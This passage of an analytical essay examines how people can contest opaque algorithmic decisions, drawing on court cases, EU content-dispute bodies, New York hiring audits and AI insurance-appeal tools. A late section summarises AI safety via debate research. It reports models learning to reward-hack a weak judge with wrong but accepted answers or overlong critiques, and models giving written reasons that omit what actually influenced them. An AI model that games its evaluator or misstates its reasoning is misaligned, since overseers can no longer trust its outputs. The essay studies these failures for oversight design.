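The research on COMPAS was mixed. A New York study found its accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 study from California found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners, while another in 2010 found that the general scale met the conventional standard but the violence scale did not. The court said it was in no position to judge the reliability of this research. Leventhal would have wanted the court to learn enough to check the substance, and Bazelon would have demanded more disclosure to Loomis, but neither happened.

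Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked how the tool worked and received few answers, yet had refused the company's request to file a brief. She wanted sentencing judges to state the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also cited a study in which a model that used only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests did as well as COMPAS. If that finding holds, Wisconsin could have used a similarly accurate method that Loomis could follow.

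The limits leave the score with an odd role, since it is useful only if it sometimes changes a sentence, yet when it tips a close case it is very nearly the deciding factor. The sentencing judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence without it, which helped persuade the higher court that it had done no harm. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. A judge may not be able to tell which he has done, and a defendant certainly can't. The law journal article *Algorithmic Injustice* argues that the ruling failed to protect due process. That criticism seems right about secrecy, because warning a judge that nobody can check a score does not help the defendant check it.

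### Dutch and Italian courts demand the calculation

European courts have been less tolerant of secrecy. Dutch authorities used a program called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen a project, such as a cattle farm, would deposit on protected nature areas, and granted permits based on the results. Environmental groups challenged some of these permits. In May 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, held that people who cannot see the choices, data and assumptions behind such a program face a "black box" and cannot argue on equal terms. The government therefore had to publish this information in good time, without waiting for a request.

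The judges did not have to master the nitrogen calculations, because publication let the groups' experts look for errors. The court struck down the whole nitrogen programme in 2019 because the government had been granting permits in return for future conservation benefits that were not certain. Even perfect knowledge of how the AERIUS software worked would not have shown whether the law allowed that.

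Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to schools around the country. Some teachers complained that it had sent them to distant provinces while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted. In April 2019 the Italian Council of State ruled in their favour. It treated the algorithm as an administrative rule, which people must be able to know and a court must be able to review in full. The ministry had to explain the formula so that people could understand the legal rule behind it. Nobody could understand how the ministry had assigned the posts, and that alone made the procedure defective.

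In further rulings that December, the court added that a human must be able to check the algorithm's decision and confirm or reject it, and that the algorithm must not discriminate. The court also refused to let suppliers keep their methods secret, reasoning that a company that sells software to a public authority accepts the transparency this requires. Challenges to Houston's teacher scores and to SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, also succeeded partly because the systems were secret and people could not check them.

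AERIUS and the Italian algorithm followed rules that an expert could read once the authorities disclosed them. Publishing the billions of settings in a neural network would satisfy the wording of the Dutch ruling but give the environmental groups little basis for a challenge. The Italian ruling is harder to satisfy because it requires a rule that people can understand, and an authority using an opaque model might not have one to provide.

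### What an official has to find out

*Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* (2023) quotes Lord Diplock's statement of the English rule that a minister must "take reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". The statement comes from a 1976 case about Tameside, where a newly elected council had dropped a plan to abolish its grammar schools. The education secretary ordered the council to go ahead with the plan. He doubted that it could select pupils for the grammar schools in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The House of Lords ruled against him because he had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers' help.

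*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that this duty should apply to officials who act on an AI system's recommendation. If the recommendation strongly influences the decision, they should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. This would fill a gap in UK law, whose safeguards for automated decisions do not apply when an official is meaningfully involved.

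For example, the Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines a Home Office tool that summarises asylum cases. Suppose an official reads a two-page summary of a 60-page interview and refuses the claim. On Huq's argument, the Home Office would have to know how often the summaries omit something important, and perhaps whether this happens more often when the claimant spoke through an interpreter. It could answer both questions by comparing a few hundred summaries with the interviews, without knowing how the model produces the summaries.

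One weakness of the duty is that authorities mostly decide for themselves how much to find out. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court said it would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig wants a stricter test where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks the existing test can be enough, because the more an authority relies on a system, the less rational it is not to know whether the system works. That argument is persuasive for an authority that has done no testing, but one that has read only the supplier's brochure and one favourable study might still satisfy the court.

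### Which conditions an AI system can meet

The people in these cases accepted what they could not follow because they could rely on a tested method, a record of results, rival experts, cross-examination, and somebody to hold liable. AI systems meet some of these conditions better than human experts do.

An authority can test a model on 10,000 old files in a day, which it could never do with a psychiatrist. But the results may still be a poor guide to the model's accuracy for a particular group. If the test includes only 20 people who speak a certain language and the model gets all of them right, its true error rate for that group could plausibly be as high as 14%. English judges may also be reluctant to use statistical evidence, even though it is the best evidence available about an opaque model. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court judge, recalls that the court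 warned in 2021 against asking judges to work out statistically whether a policy carries an unacceptable risk of unfairness, a task for which it thought them badly equipped.

A record of results takes longer to build up. A surgeon's last 500 operations are a fair guide to the next one, but a supplier that replaces its model twice a year has to start a new record each time. An authority could keep the old version, but it would miss any improvements. The authority also has more at stake than a hospital with one bad surgeon because, as Sales points out, a mistake in an algorithm can quickly affect many decisions.

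Rival experts can challenge a model's data and test results if they have access to them. But they can't find the faulty step in its reasoning, as the petrol manufacturers' scientists did with the EPA's equation. A second AI system might disagree with the first, but a judge would then have two opinions that nobody can follow. If the two systems agreed, that might be because both had learned the same mistake.

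Cross-examination works better on a model than on a human witness in one respect, because a lawyer can rerun the model with one fact changed, whereas a human witness would remember the previous answer and try to be consistent. But the experiments with hidden hints showed that she cannot trust the reasons the model gives. Sales expects courts to hear and cross-examine technical experts about these systems more often, which he says will be expensive and slow.

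A model cannot pay damages or lose a licence, which matters most in medicine, where a patient can sue the surgeon. It mattered less in the other cases, since people generally cannot sue judges or nuclear commissioners personally over a wrong decision. The commissioners did have to put their names to the decision and publish their reasons, and two of them used the chance to object. The law can make an organisation that uses AI pay for mistakes, and the organisation can put a person's name to each decision, but that person may have no reasons of her own to publish.

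### Whether the precedents carry over

Sales argues that judges already have many of the tools they need, because they have struggled with statistics and technical evidence before. He would adapt the rules where necessary. The rules could require authorities to explain a system before a claim begins and, where there are signs of a wider problem, to bear the burden of showing that it works properly. He would also allow some claims after the usual three months, because gathering evidence about an opaque system takes time.

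The same lecture contains much of the case against treating AI like any other expert. When Parliament gives a power to a particular official, that official may have no right to hand it over to software. Sales also describes fairness as a matter of human responses, such as empathy and open-mindedness. At a hearing, the experience of being heard by another human has value even if the person says nothing new. A system that predicts a person's behaviour from her past may fail to treat her as someone who can change. He concludes that humans need to stay involved in at least some kinds of decision.

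Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, trace such disagreements to different ideas of what contesting a decision is for. If it is for correcting errors, courts could give a well-tested model whose results are open to challenge the kind of deference they gave the nuclear commission. If it is for respecting the person, greater accuracy cannot make up for the missing reasons. Metikoš and van Domselaar lean towards a relational view, which values contestation because it respects people as social beings. They also want the right to an explanation to work in practice.

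The older cases support less deference than they seem to, even as a way of correcting errors. The judges in *Ethyl* did not understand the science of lead, but scientists working for the manufacturers and for other government departments that criticised the EPA did. Bazelon could leave the substance to them, and Leventhal could learn from their arguments. With an opaque model, the judge has nobody to learn from, and better procedure can only bring out disputes about the data and the results.

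Medicine comes closer to a precedent for relying on results without understanding the mechanism. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials have shown that it helps, although researchers still disagree about how it works. But a doctor can see whether the patient improves and stop the treatment if not. When a judge sends a defendant to prison partly because of a risk score, nobody can find out whether he would have reoffended on probation.

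## Expert bodies and auditors that review on a person's behalf

The judges who ruled on leaded petrol could rely on scientists from both sides to argue about the evidence. A refused applicant usually has no such experts, but the law can provide one. If a competent and independent expert checks the decision, the applicant may not have to understand it herself.

An expert body can remove two of the obstacles Burrell described. Its staff can study a secret model in confidence, as the court or authority that weighs trade secrets in a case like CK's already does, and they have training the applicant lacks. It is less clear what they can do about a model they cannot follow either. The EU's dispute bodies for social media and New York City's compulsory audits of hiring software have both run long enough to provide some evidence.

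### A photo removed from Facebook

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to online platforms of all sizes since February 2024, gives people several ways to challenge the removal of a post, including taking the dispute to an outside body. A photographer from Czechia did so after Facebook removed one of their artistic nudes, even though blurring hid both nipples, as the rules of Facebook's owner, Meta, require.

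Under Article 17 of the Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, a platform that removes a post must send the user a statement of reasons. The platform must give the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, why the post breaks that rule, and how the user can challenge the decision. It must also disclose whether software found the post or helped decide to remove it. In this case, Meta would have had to name its rule on adult nudity and explain why the photo broke it.

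This is close to the justification Górski wants from lenders, because it connects the facts to a rule without describing what happened inside a model. A false justification is less dangerous here than it was for CK. The photographer has the photo and the rules are public, so anyone can check the photo against the rules.

Article 20 gives the user at least six months to appeal to the platform itself, free of charge. The platform must decide these appeals under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions this way and platforms reversed 30% of them.

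That is about 226,000 appeals a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take roughly 940 people working eight-hour shifts across all the platforms. Having a person review every appeal therefore seems feasible, but "supervise" could also describe a manager who oversees a program that decides most appeals. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) includes a question about how the Commission enforces the ban on deciding appeals solely by automated means.

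Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to an outside body, with or without appealing to the platform first. A national regulator certifies these bodies for up to five years if they are independent and have the necessary expertise. They normally have 90 days to decide.

The photographer submitted the dispute to Appeals Centre Europe, a body based in Dublin, in December 2025. Its staff compared the photo with Meta's rules and disagreed with Meta, without needing to find out how Facebook had come to remove it. They recommended restoring the photo for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

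### What happens to most disputes

Most users get much less. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. By the end of March it had decided more than 10,200 of them:

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Overturned the platform after seeing the content | 1,714 |
| Upheld the platform after seeing the content | 1,193 |
| Decided for the user by default, without seeing it | 7,378 |

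In a default decision, the centre ruled for the user without examining the case because the platform did not send the content within 30 days. Most of these disputes concerned suspended accounts. More than 5,000 eligible users challenged a suspension, but the centre received the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150 cases. Some platforms said they could not find the content. Others sent something of little use, such as the user's profile text.

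These decisions do not bind the platforms. The law only requires platforms to engage "in good faith", and Appeals Centre Europe often does not learn what platforms do after a decision. It sent them more than 1,000 decisions on disputes brought by three groups that campaign against hate speech, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, follows up on its decisions more systematically. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that platforms ended up treating the content the way User Rights thought they should in 64.9% of cases. The figure was almost 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform from the start. Complainants got what they wanted from TikTok 69% of the time and from Meta less than 7%.

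Users win most of the disputes that the bodies examine. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 59% of the decisions it could review, and 52% of those where the platform had removed a post. The European Commission also reports a 52% overturn rate for closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. Eder and Russo, who work at User Rights, report that it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, though in many of its cases it ruled for the user because information was missing.

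These percentages show that outside reviewers often disagree with the platform when they can see the post. The percentages do not measure how often platforms are wrong overall, because people mostly dispute decisions that look wrong to them.

### Bias audits of hiring software in New York

New York City requires audits of hiring software rather than of individual hiring decisions. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), enforced since July 2023, allows an employer to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool, which qualifications the tool assesses and how to ask for a different selection process.

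The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines this as the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 200 men (25%) and 40 of 200 women (20%) for interviews, the women's impact ratio is 0.8.

The auditor can calculate this for any model, however opaque, because it depends only on who applied and whom the tool selected. But the ratio does not show whether the tool chose suitable people or misread a CV. A program that picked applicants at random would score well, since it would select every group at about the same rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met its duty to publish, although ordinary discrimination law still applies to it.

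Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. By early November 2024, researchers had found 116 audits in total.

Many of the other employers may not have broken the law, because each one judges for itself whether its tool is covered. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer whose recruiter reads the 60 highest-scoring applications could say the score was one factor among several. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has an exempt one, or is ignoring the law.

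The city's enforcement has been weak too. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

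DCWP, as the department is known, said in testimony on another bill that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence". Lack of expertise is a poor excuse for missing 16 problems in published documents, because the Comptroller's staff did not need to understand any hiring model to find them. The department could also have consulted the city's technology office but did not.

The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including that it handle complaints better and, where appropriate, ask companies to demonstrate their tools. It also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more staff, and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts tougher enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

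### Who chooses the reviewer, and what the reviewer can do

The two systems differ in almost every choice that lawmakers have to make when they set up a reviewer:

| | EU dispute body | New York auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | The user, from certified bodies | The employer |
| Who pays | The platform | The employer |
| What it examines | The post, if the platform sends it | Who applied and whom the tool selected |
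| What it judges | One decision | The tool's effect on groups |
| What follows | A recommendation | A published summary |

An auditor that depends on an employer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The EU bodies have a reason to favor users, because they charge platforms for cases that users bring, and a body known for siding with users may attract more cases. The Act forbids linking members' pay to the outcome, but this shields individual reviewers from the incentive better than it shields the body as a whole. A regulator could remove both incentives by assigning reviewers at random and paying them from a fee on the whole industry.

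A reviewer's start-up funding can also raise doubts about its impartiality. Appeals Centre Europe began with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. The centre's results do not suggest that it favours Meta. It overturned 55% of the Facebook removals it could review, compared with 49% of TikTok's.

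Reviewers' access to evidence has turned out to matter more than who pays for the review. In 2025 YouTube sent the centre no content, saying that the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, as *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement. New York's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, so one audit may be much more thorough than another.

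Lawmakers could improve access to the content by making default decisions binding, so that a platform that sent nothing would have to restore the account. The drawback is that many of these users probably deserved their suspension. In the few suspension cases where Appeals Centre Europe saw the content, it agreed with the platform about 65% of the time. But a platform could avoid restoring those accounts by sending the content, which is the purpose of the rule. According to Tar (2026), in *EU DSA dispute settlement study includes focus on platform data and enforcement*, the Commission has ordered a study of the dispute bodies that covers data-sharing and the enforcement of their decisions across borders.

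A body that rules on individual cases can fix one person's situation, but it hears only from people who complain. The DSA therefore also requires the largest platforms to undergo audits of their whole system. The accounting firm KPMG compared the audit reports for 2024/2025 and found that 43% gave a negative opinion on the duty to promptly answer people who report a post and tell them how to challenge the answer. A dispute body would rarely discover this failure, because users who never hear of the body do not bring it their cases.

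Individual cases can still reveal a fault in the system if somebody collects them. The Slovak organisation digiQ sent Slovak-language posts attacking Roma, migrants and other groups to Appeals Centre Europe. The centre disagreed with the platforms in 84% of the cases it could review. This suggests that the platforms moderate Slovak posts poorly, which a user with one dispute could not have shown.

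The reviewer's remit also matters. Appeals Centre Europe checks only whether a platform followed its own rules. HateAid (2025), which supports victims of online abuse, wanted to know whether posts were illegal, so it sent the Centre only two test cases. This limit matters less to people whose posts a platform has removed, because platforms based 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 on their own terms. But a user who thinks a rule itself is unfair needs to go to court.

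### When the experts cannot follow the system either

The EU's dispute bodies and New York's auditors use methods that work without anyone understanding the model, but only for certain complaints. The reviewer at Appeals Centre Europe ignores the platform's software and makes a fresh decision about the photo, while the New York auditor counts results.

A fresh decision is useful if the expert can judge the case at least as well as the system did. A trained person can see whether blurring covers a nipple. It is much harder to judge an account that a platform suspended because the timing of its posts matched that of 5,000 fake accounts. An expert who asked for the account's last post might receive an ordinary holiday photo, which would neither support nor refute the suspension. She would need data about the other accounts, and even then only the software might be able to recognise the pattern.

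The same is true of loans and suspected fraud. If the system is more accurate than human reviewers, an outside expert, however independent, is no better able to review its decisions than the company's own reviewer. Both need further evidence, or facts that the system lacked.

An expert body could run tests that an applicant cannot. A lender might refuse to let applicants test hundreds of altered files because they could use the results to copy its model, but it would have less reason to refuse a body bound by confidentiality. The body's staff could change an applicant's postcode, remove a doubtful entry from her file, or run the file through 100 equally good models and count how many reject her. If these tests showed that the rejection depended on her postcode or on the lender's arbitrary choice of model, the staff could tell her so.

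Finding factual errors is harder to delegate to an expert body. An expert who reads in a file that the applicant went bankrupt in 2021 may have no reason to doubt it, and only the applicant knows that the bankruptcy was somebody else's. Even a competent body therefore has to show her what the file contains, so it cannot replace the right to see one's own data.

Delegating the review can give people some of the reasons they are owed. Eder and colleagues argue that a well-reasoned decision shows users how the body considered their arguments and helps them decide whether to go to court. The photographer heard from people who had looked at the picture and could defend their conclusion. If the experts cannot judge the case either, they can report what they tested but cannot give reasons of their own. A default decision also contains no reasons about the user's case.

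### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two frontier AI companies let outside evaluators work more closely with them in late 2026, Anthropic in October and OpenAI in November. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had already tested models from both.

An evaluator working inside a company can find faults that no outsider could. For example, she could check whether the company runs the safety tests it describes and acts on the results, without having to explain how any model reaches its outputs.

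Even complete access does not make a model understandable. Anthropic's researchers have complete access to its models, but circuit tracing gave them only partial explanations of how a model processes short prompts.

Suppose a lender uses one of these models to refuse a woman a loan. The evaluators might publish a finding that the model's written reasons often leave out what influenced it. She could cite their report when she asks the lender or a data protection authority to look beyond the reasons in her letter. But the evaluators do not have her file, the lender's instructions to the model or the lender's cut-off score. They have no duty to hear her complaint, and neither they nor the developer can reverse the refusal. To get the refusal reversed, she would need a reviewer with similar access at the lender and the power to change its decision.

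## AI advocates for people who contest a decision

A reviewer who can see a lender's records and reverse its decision to refuse a loan still needs someone to show her what might be wrong with the decision. A lawyer can do that, but few people hire one over a loan or a medical bill. Some American patients now use AI instead when a health insurer refuses to cover a treatment. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) reports that insurers also use AI to deny care.

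### Appeals against health insurers

Patients appealed fewer than 1% of the roughly 73 million denials issued in 2023 by insurers that sell plans under the Affordable Care Act, according to PBS News Hour's *How patients are using AI to fight denied insurance claims* (2025). People seem more likely to appeal the denials they remember. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) cites a survey of more than 4,500 working-age adults with private insurance, in which 21% said that they or a relative had had a denial in the past year. About half of that group had appealed.

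Claimable, a company founded in 2023, charges $50 to appeal an insurance denial. The patient enters the details on its website, and a language model writes a letter that draws on medical studies, insurance law, clinical policies and earlier appeals. The company lets the model use only sources its staff have chosen, to keep it from inventing any, which also limits the service to 28 conditions and 90 treatments, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. *3rd player enters the AI arms race between payers and health systems* (2026) reports that Claimable sends the letter to the insurer and sometimes also to executives, politicians and journalists.

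Counterforce Health, a nonprofit, offers a similar service for free. Its founders used databases of treatment codes, lawsuits against insurers, and rulings by the independent reviewers who hear appeals after the insurer has refused twice. A patient can upload her policy, medical records and denial letter and get an appeal letter in under a minute, according to CityView's *Counterforce Health, an NC-based company, uses AI to fight health insurance denials*.

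These tools can help write an appeal without information about how the insurer's software reached its decision. The letter in GetMyYes' *Free Health Insurance Appeal Letter Template* quotes the insurer's stated reason word for word, quotes the part of the plan that covers the treatment, and adds the doctor's evidence that the patient needs it. The stated reason may not be the real one, but the insurer still has to base its refusal on the plan. A patient's claim file may also contain useful evidence. Most Americans can request theirs, and some have won after recordings of phone calls showed that the insurer's staff had introduced errors, according to ProPublica's *Find Out Why Health Insurance Denied Your Claim*.

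Claimable reports that about three in four of its users get their denial reversed. How much its letters contribute is unclear, because many appeals succeed without them. Unell puts the success rate at about 35% for ACA plans and over 80% for Medicare Advantage, a type of private plan mainly for older people. If Claimable's users came equally from both groups, nearly 60% would win with ordinary letters. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) describes a lawsuit over nH Predict, an algorithm that UnitedHealth used in connection with care after a hospital stay, in which the plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of denials were reversed on appeal.

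Counterforce tested its tool at a rheumatology clinic in North Carolina. The local broadcaster WECT reported that staff prepared appeals faster and won more of them, according to Wikiwand's *Counterforce Health*. But nobody seems to have run a randomised trial comparing such tools with ordinary letters.

The tools may help mostly by getting more people to appeal. If patients appeal 10 of 1,000 denials and win 35% of the time, raising the success rate to 75% with better letters would reverse four more denials. Raising the number of appeals to 100 without improving the letters would instead reverse about 30 more, though fewer if the new appeals were weaker.

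Managed Healthcare Executive's *Power to the Patients* reports that insurers have said little publicly about their use of AI. According to Stateline's *AI vs. AI*, UnitedHealth told reporters that a board of clinicians, scientists and other experts checks its models for accuracy and fairness. Insurers are more outspoken about the AI that hospitals and doctors use for billing. They predict in their studies that it could add billions to health costs, while the companies that make it blame the billing system (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Counterforce is also developing a program that phones insurers for patients. If the insurer's phone line is automated too, two AI systems will handle the dispute without a person on the call.

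### How a debate could expose one false step

If both sides submit long, expert arguments, the person deciding the appeal may be unable to follow either. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to choose between them anyway. The paper is about training AI systems that know more than the people supervising them, but an appeal presents much the same problem.

"AI Safety via Debate" proposes that two equally able systems each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks one winner, so each system has a reason to expose the other's false statements. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

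Suppose a hospital bill has 1,024 lines. The insurer's system calculates that the plan covers $48,000, and the patient's system calculates $51,000. The judge has no time to check every line, so she asks the insurer's system for two subtotals, one for each half of the bill. If its total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong, and the patient's system picks that half. The insurer's system then splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds only one line is left, perhaps a $3,000 back brace, and the judge checks whether the plan covers it. If the insurer's system was right about every line, the patient's system can't lead her to an error.

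Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A beginner cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but if another champion responds and the two play to the end, the beginner can count the score.

They also describe the method mathematically. Let H be a quick check that the judge can do herself, which gives 1 if she accepts a claim. With one system presenting evidence x about a question q, she can settle questions of the form "is there an x for which H(q, x) = 1?" With two systems taking turns, she can settle questions of the form

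∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

This means the first system can make a statement and then answer whatever the second replies, and so on until the judge accepts its claim. With enough rounds, this covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that computers can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but that may take an enormous amount of time. The theorem assumes that both systems argue perfectly and that the judge makes no mistake in the final check.

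### A refused scan

Medical refusals rarely depend on arithmetic alone, but a debate can narrow them down in a similar way. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a scan of a woman's back because her plan requires six weeks of physiotherapy first. The insurer's AI system argues that she had only four weeks. Her AI advocate replies that a second clinic treated her for two more weeks in April. The insurer's system answers that those sessions were for her shoulder, and her advocate cites page 143 of her 200-page records, where the clinic's notes describe exercises for her lower back.

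The reviewer reads page 143 and finds that the patient's system is right. She can skip most of the other pages because the insurer's system had a strong incentive to point out any page that contradicted this one. In the original proposal, a debater loses if even one of its claims is exposed as false. But an insurer might have a second, valid ground for refusing, so the reviewer also has to ask whether the refusal depended on the physiotherapy.

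Now suppose that both systems agree about the physiotherapy but disagree about whether a scan would change the woman's treatment. The insurer's system predicts from thousands of similar patients that it would not, while hers predicts that it would. The file cannot settle this, and if the reviewer cannot assess the predictions herself, she will probably choose the one that sounds better. Debate finds errors only where the judge can settle the final disputed point, so it is much better suited to catching misread records and misapplied rules than to checking predictions that the systems make better than the reviewer does.

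### Experiments with weaker judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. Debaters who could read the story argued for different answers over three rounds before a judge who could not read it, and software marked which of their quotations came from the text. The researchers also tested a lone AI adviser that argued for one assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

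| Judge | Question only | Lone adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Some of this improvement came from the debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate beat a lone adviser on all of them. But when the judge saw the same material as the debaters, debate gave little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. The dispute about page 143 resembles the experiment with hidden stories, while the dispute about the predictions is closer to these less successful tests.

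More recent work suggests when debate helps even if nothing is hidden. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debates in which one AI model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with its solution, and a weaker model judged. In three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the solver. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Further rebuttals made no measurable difference. This suggests that a patient's advocate should focus on one specific objection that the reviewer can check.

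*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people and several AI judges on questions about unfamiliar technologies. About half of the people began with a false belief. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, but a lone adviser did not help. Although 58% is not much better than guessing between two answers, combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65%.

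Debate helped the AI judges less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could have been chance. An insurer that uses a cheap model to judge appeals could lose the benefit of debate.

### Arguments too long to search

A dishonest debater can hide a flaw by making an argument too complicated to check. Suppose the insurer's system divides its case into 1,000 claims about medical studies that each take days to check. The patient's system may detect that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to identify which claim to challenge. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it appeared in early experiments as well as in theory.

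*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest side can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses far more. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, which loses much of the time debate was supposed to save.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution that keeps debates short. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to state how probable each claim is. The prover then chooses one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low. The estimator can now win without finding the flaw itself, provided it gives many claims a low probability and the prover cannot show that any particular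 estimate is wrong.

The researchers prove that an honest estimator can win on average without using much more computation than a dishonest prover. But some correct arguments also lose. If a conclusion requires 1,000 independent claims to be true, and each is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is only about 37% likely. If each claim is 99.99% likely, the conclusion is about 90% likely. The method rejects arguments that depend on such small differences in probability because it cannot tell which are true. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects its definition of this dependence, which had caused an error in the main theorem.

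If appeals worked this way, the outcome would depend heavily on which side had to prove its case. An insurer that had to justify its refusal would lose if its argument was too complicated to test. A patient who had to prove that she needed the scan could lose even with a correct argument if it was too complicated to test.

### Judges who respond to style

An argument's style can also sway judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of them, one side used jargon, longer speeches, logical fallacies or a misleading early framing. These styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it accused the right person. The researchers could not establish an effect for any single style.

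A real debate might be less vulnerable, because the researchers kept only altered debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out the trick. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive lone advisers made them less accurate. A patient's well-written letter is therefore most likely to mislead a reviewer when nobody answers it.

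Systems can also learn to exploit a judge during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its answers. The model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from about 73% to 75%. But the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing very long critiques, until the researchers limited them to 150 words. An appeals body could set a similar limit, although a patient with a rare disease might need more space.

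### The same model on both sides

Only a few companies make the leading models, so the insurer and the patient may well use the same one. Irving and colleagues recommend giving both sides the same model because it makes them equally strong. The debaters in the study by Carro and colleagues were also copies of one model, and people still benefited from their arguments.

But copies of one model also share gaps in knowledge. If the model learned from old studies that a drug is experimental, neither side may mention the trial that proved it works. Carro and colleagues found a related problem when AI judges discussed a case. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 17% of the time and a wrong answer only 9%. In panels of different models, they gave up correct answers 11% of the time and wrong ones 28%. A patient's advocate could run on a model from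 a different developer than the insurer's and search current research before writing.

If one side has a much stronger system, however, that system may make false claims that the other side cannot refute. Appeal tools are inexpensive. Counterforce is free and GetMyYes charges $5 or $20, according to GetMyYes' *Health insurance appeal help, step by step*. But an insurer has millions of past claims to learn from and knows which arguments its reviewers accept. Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar argued in 2025 that people need "agent advocates" under their own control, and that the public should have access to the computing power and models to run them. Access to documents may matter even more. Both debaters in the experiments with hidden stories could read the whole text, whereas a patient who hasn't obtained her claim file lacks documents that the insurer has.

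### A flood of appeals

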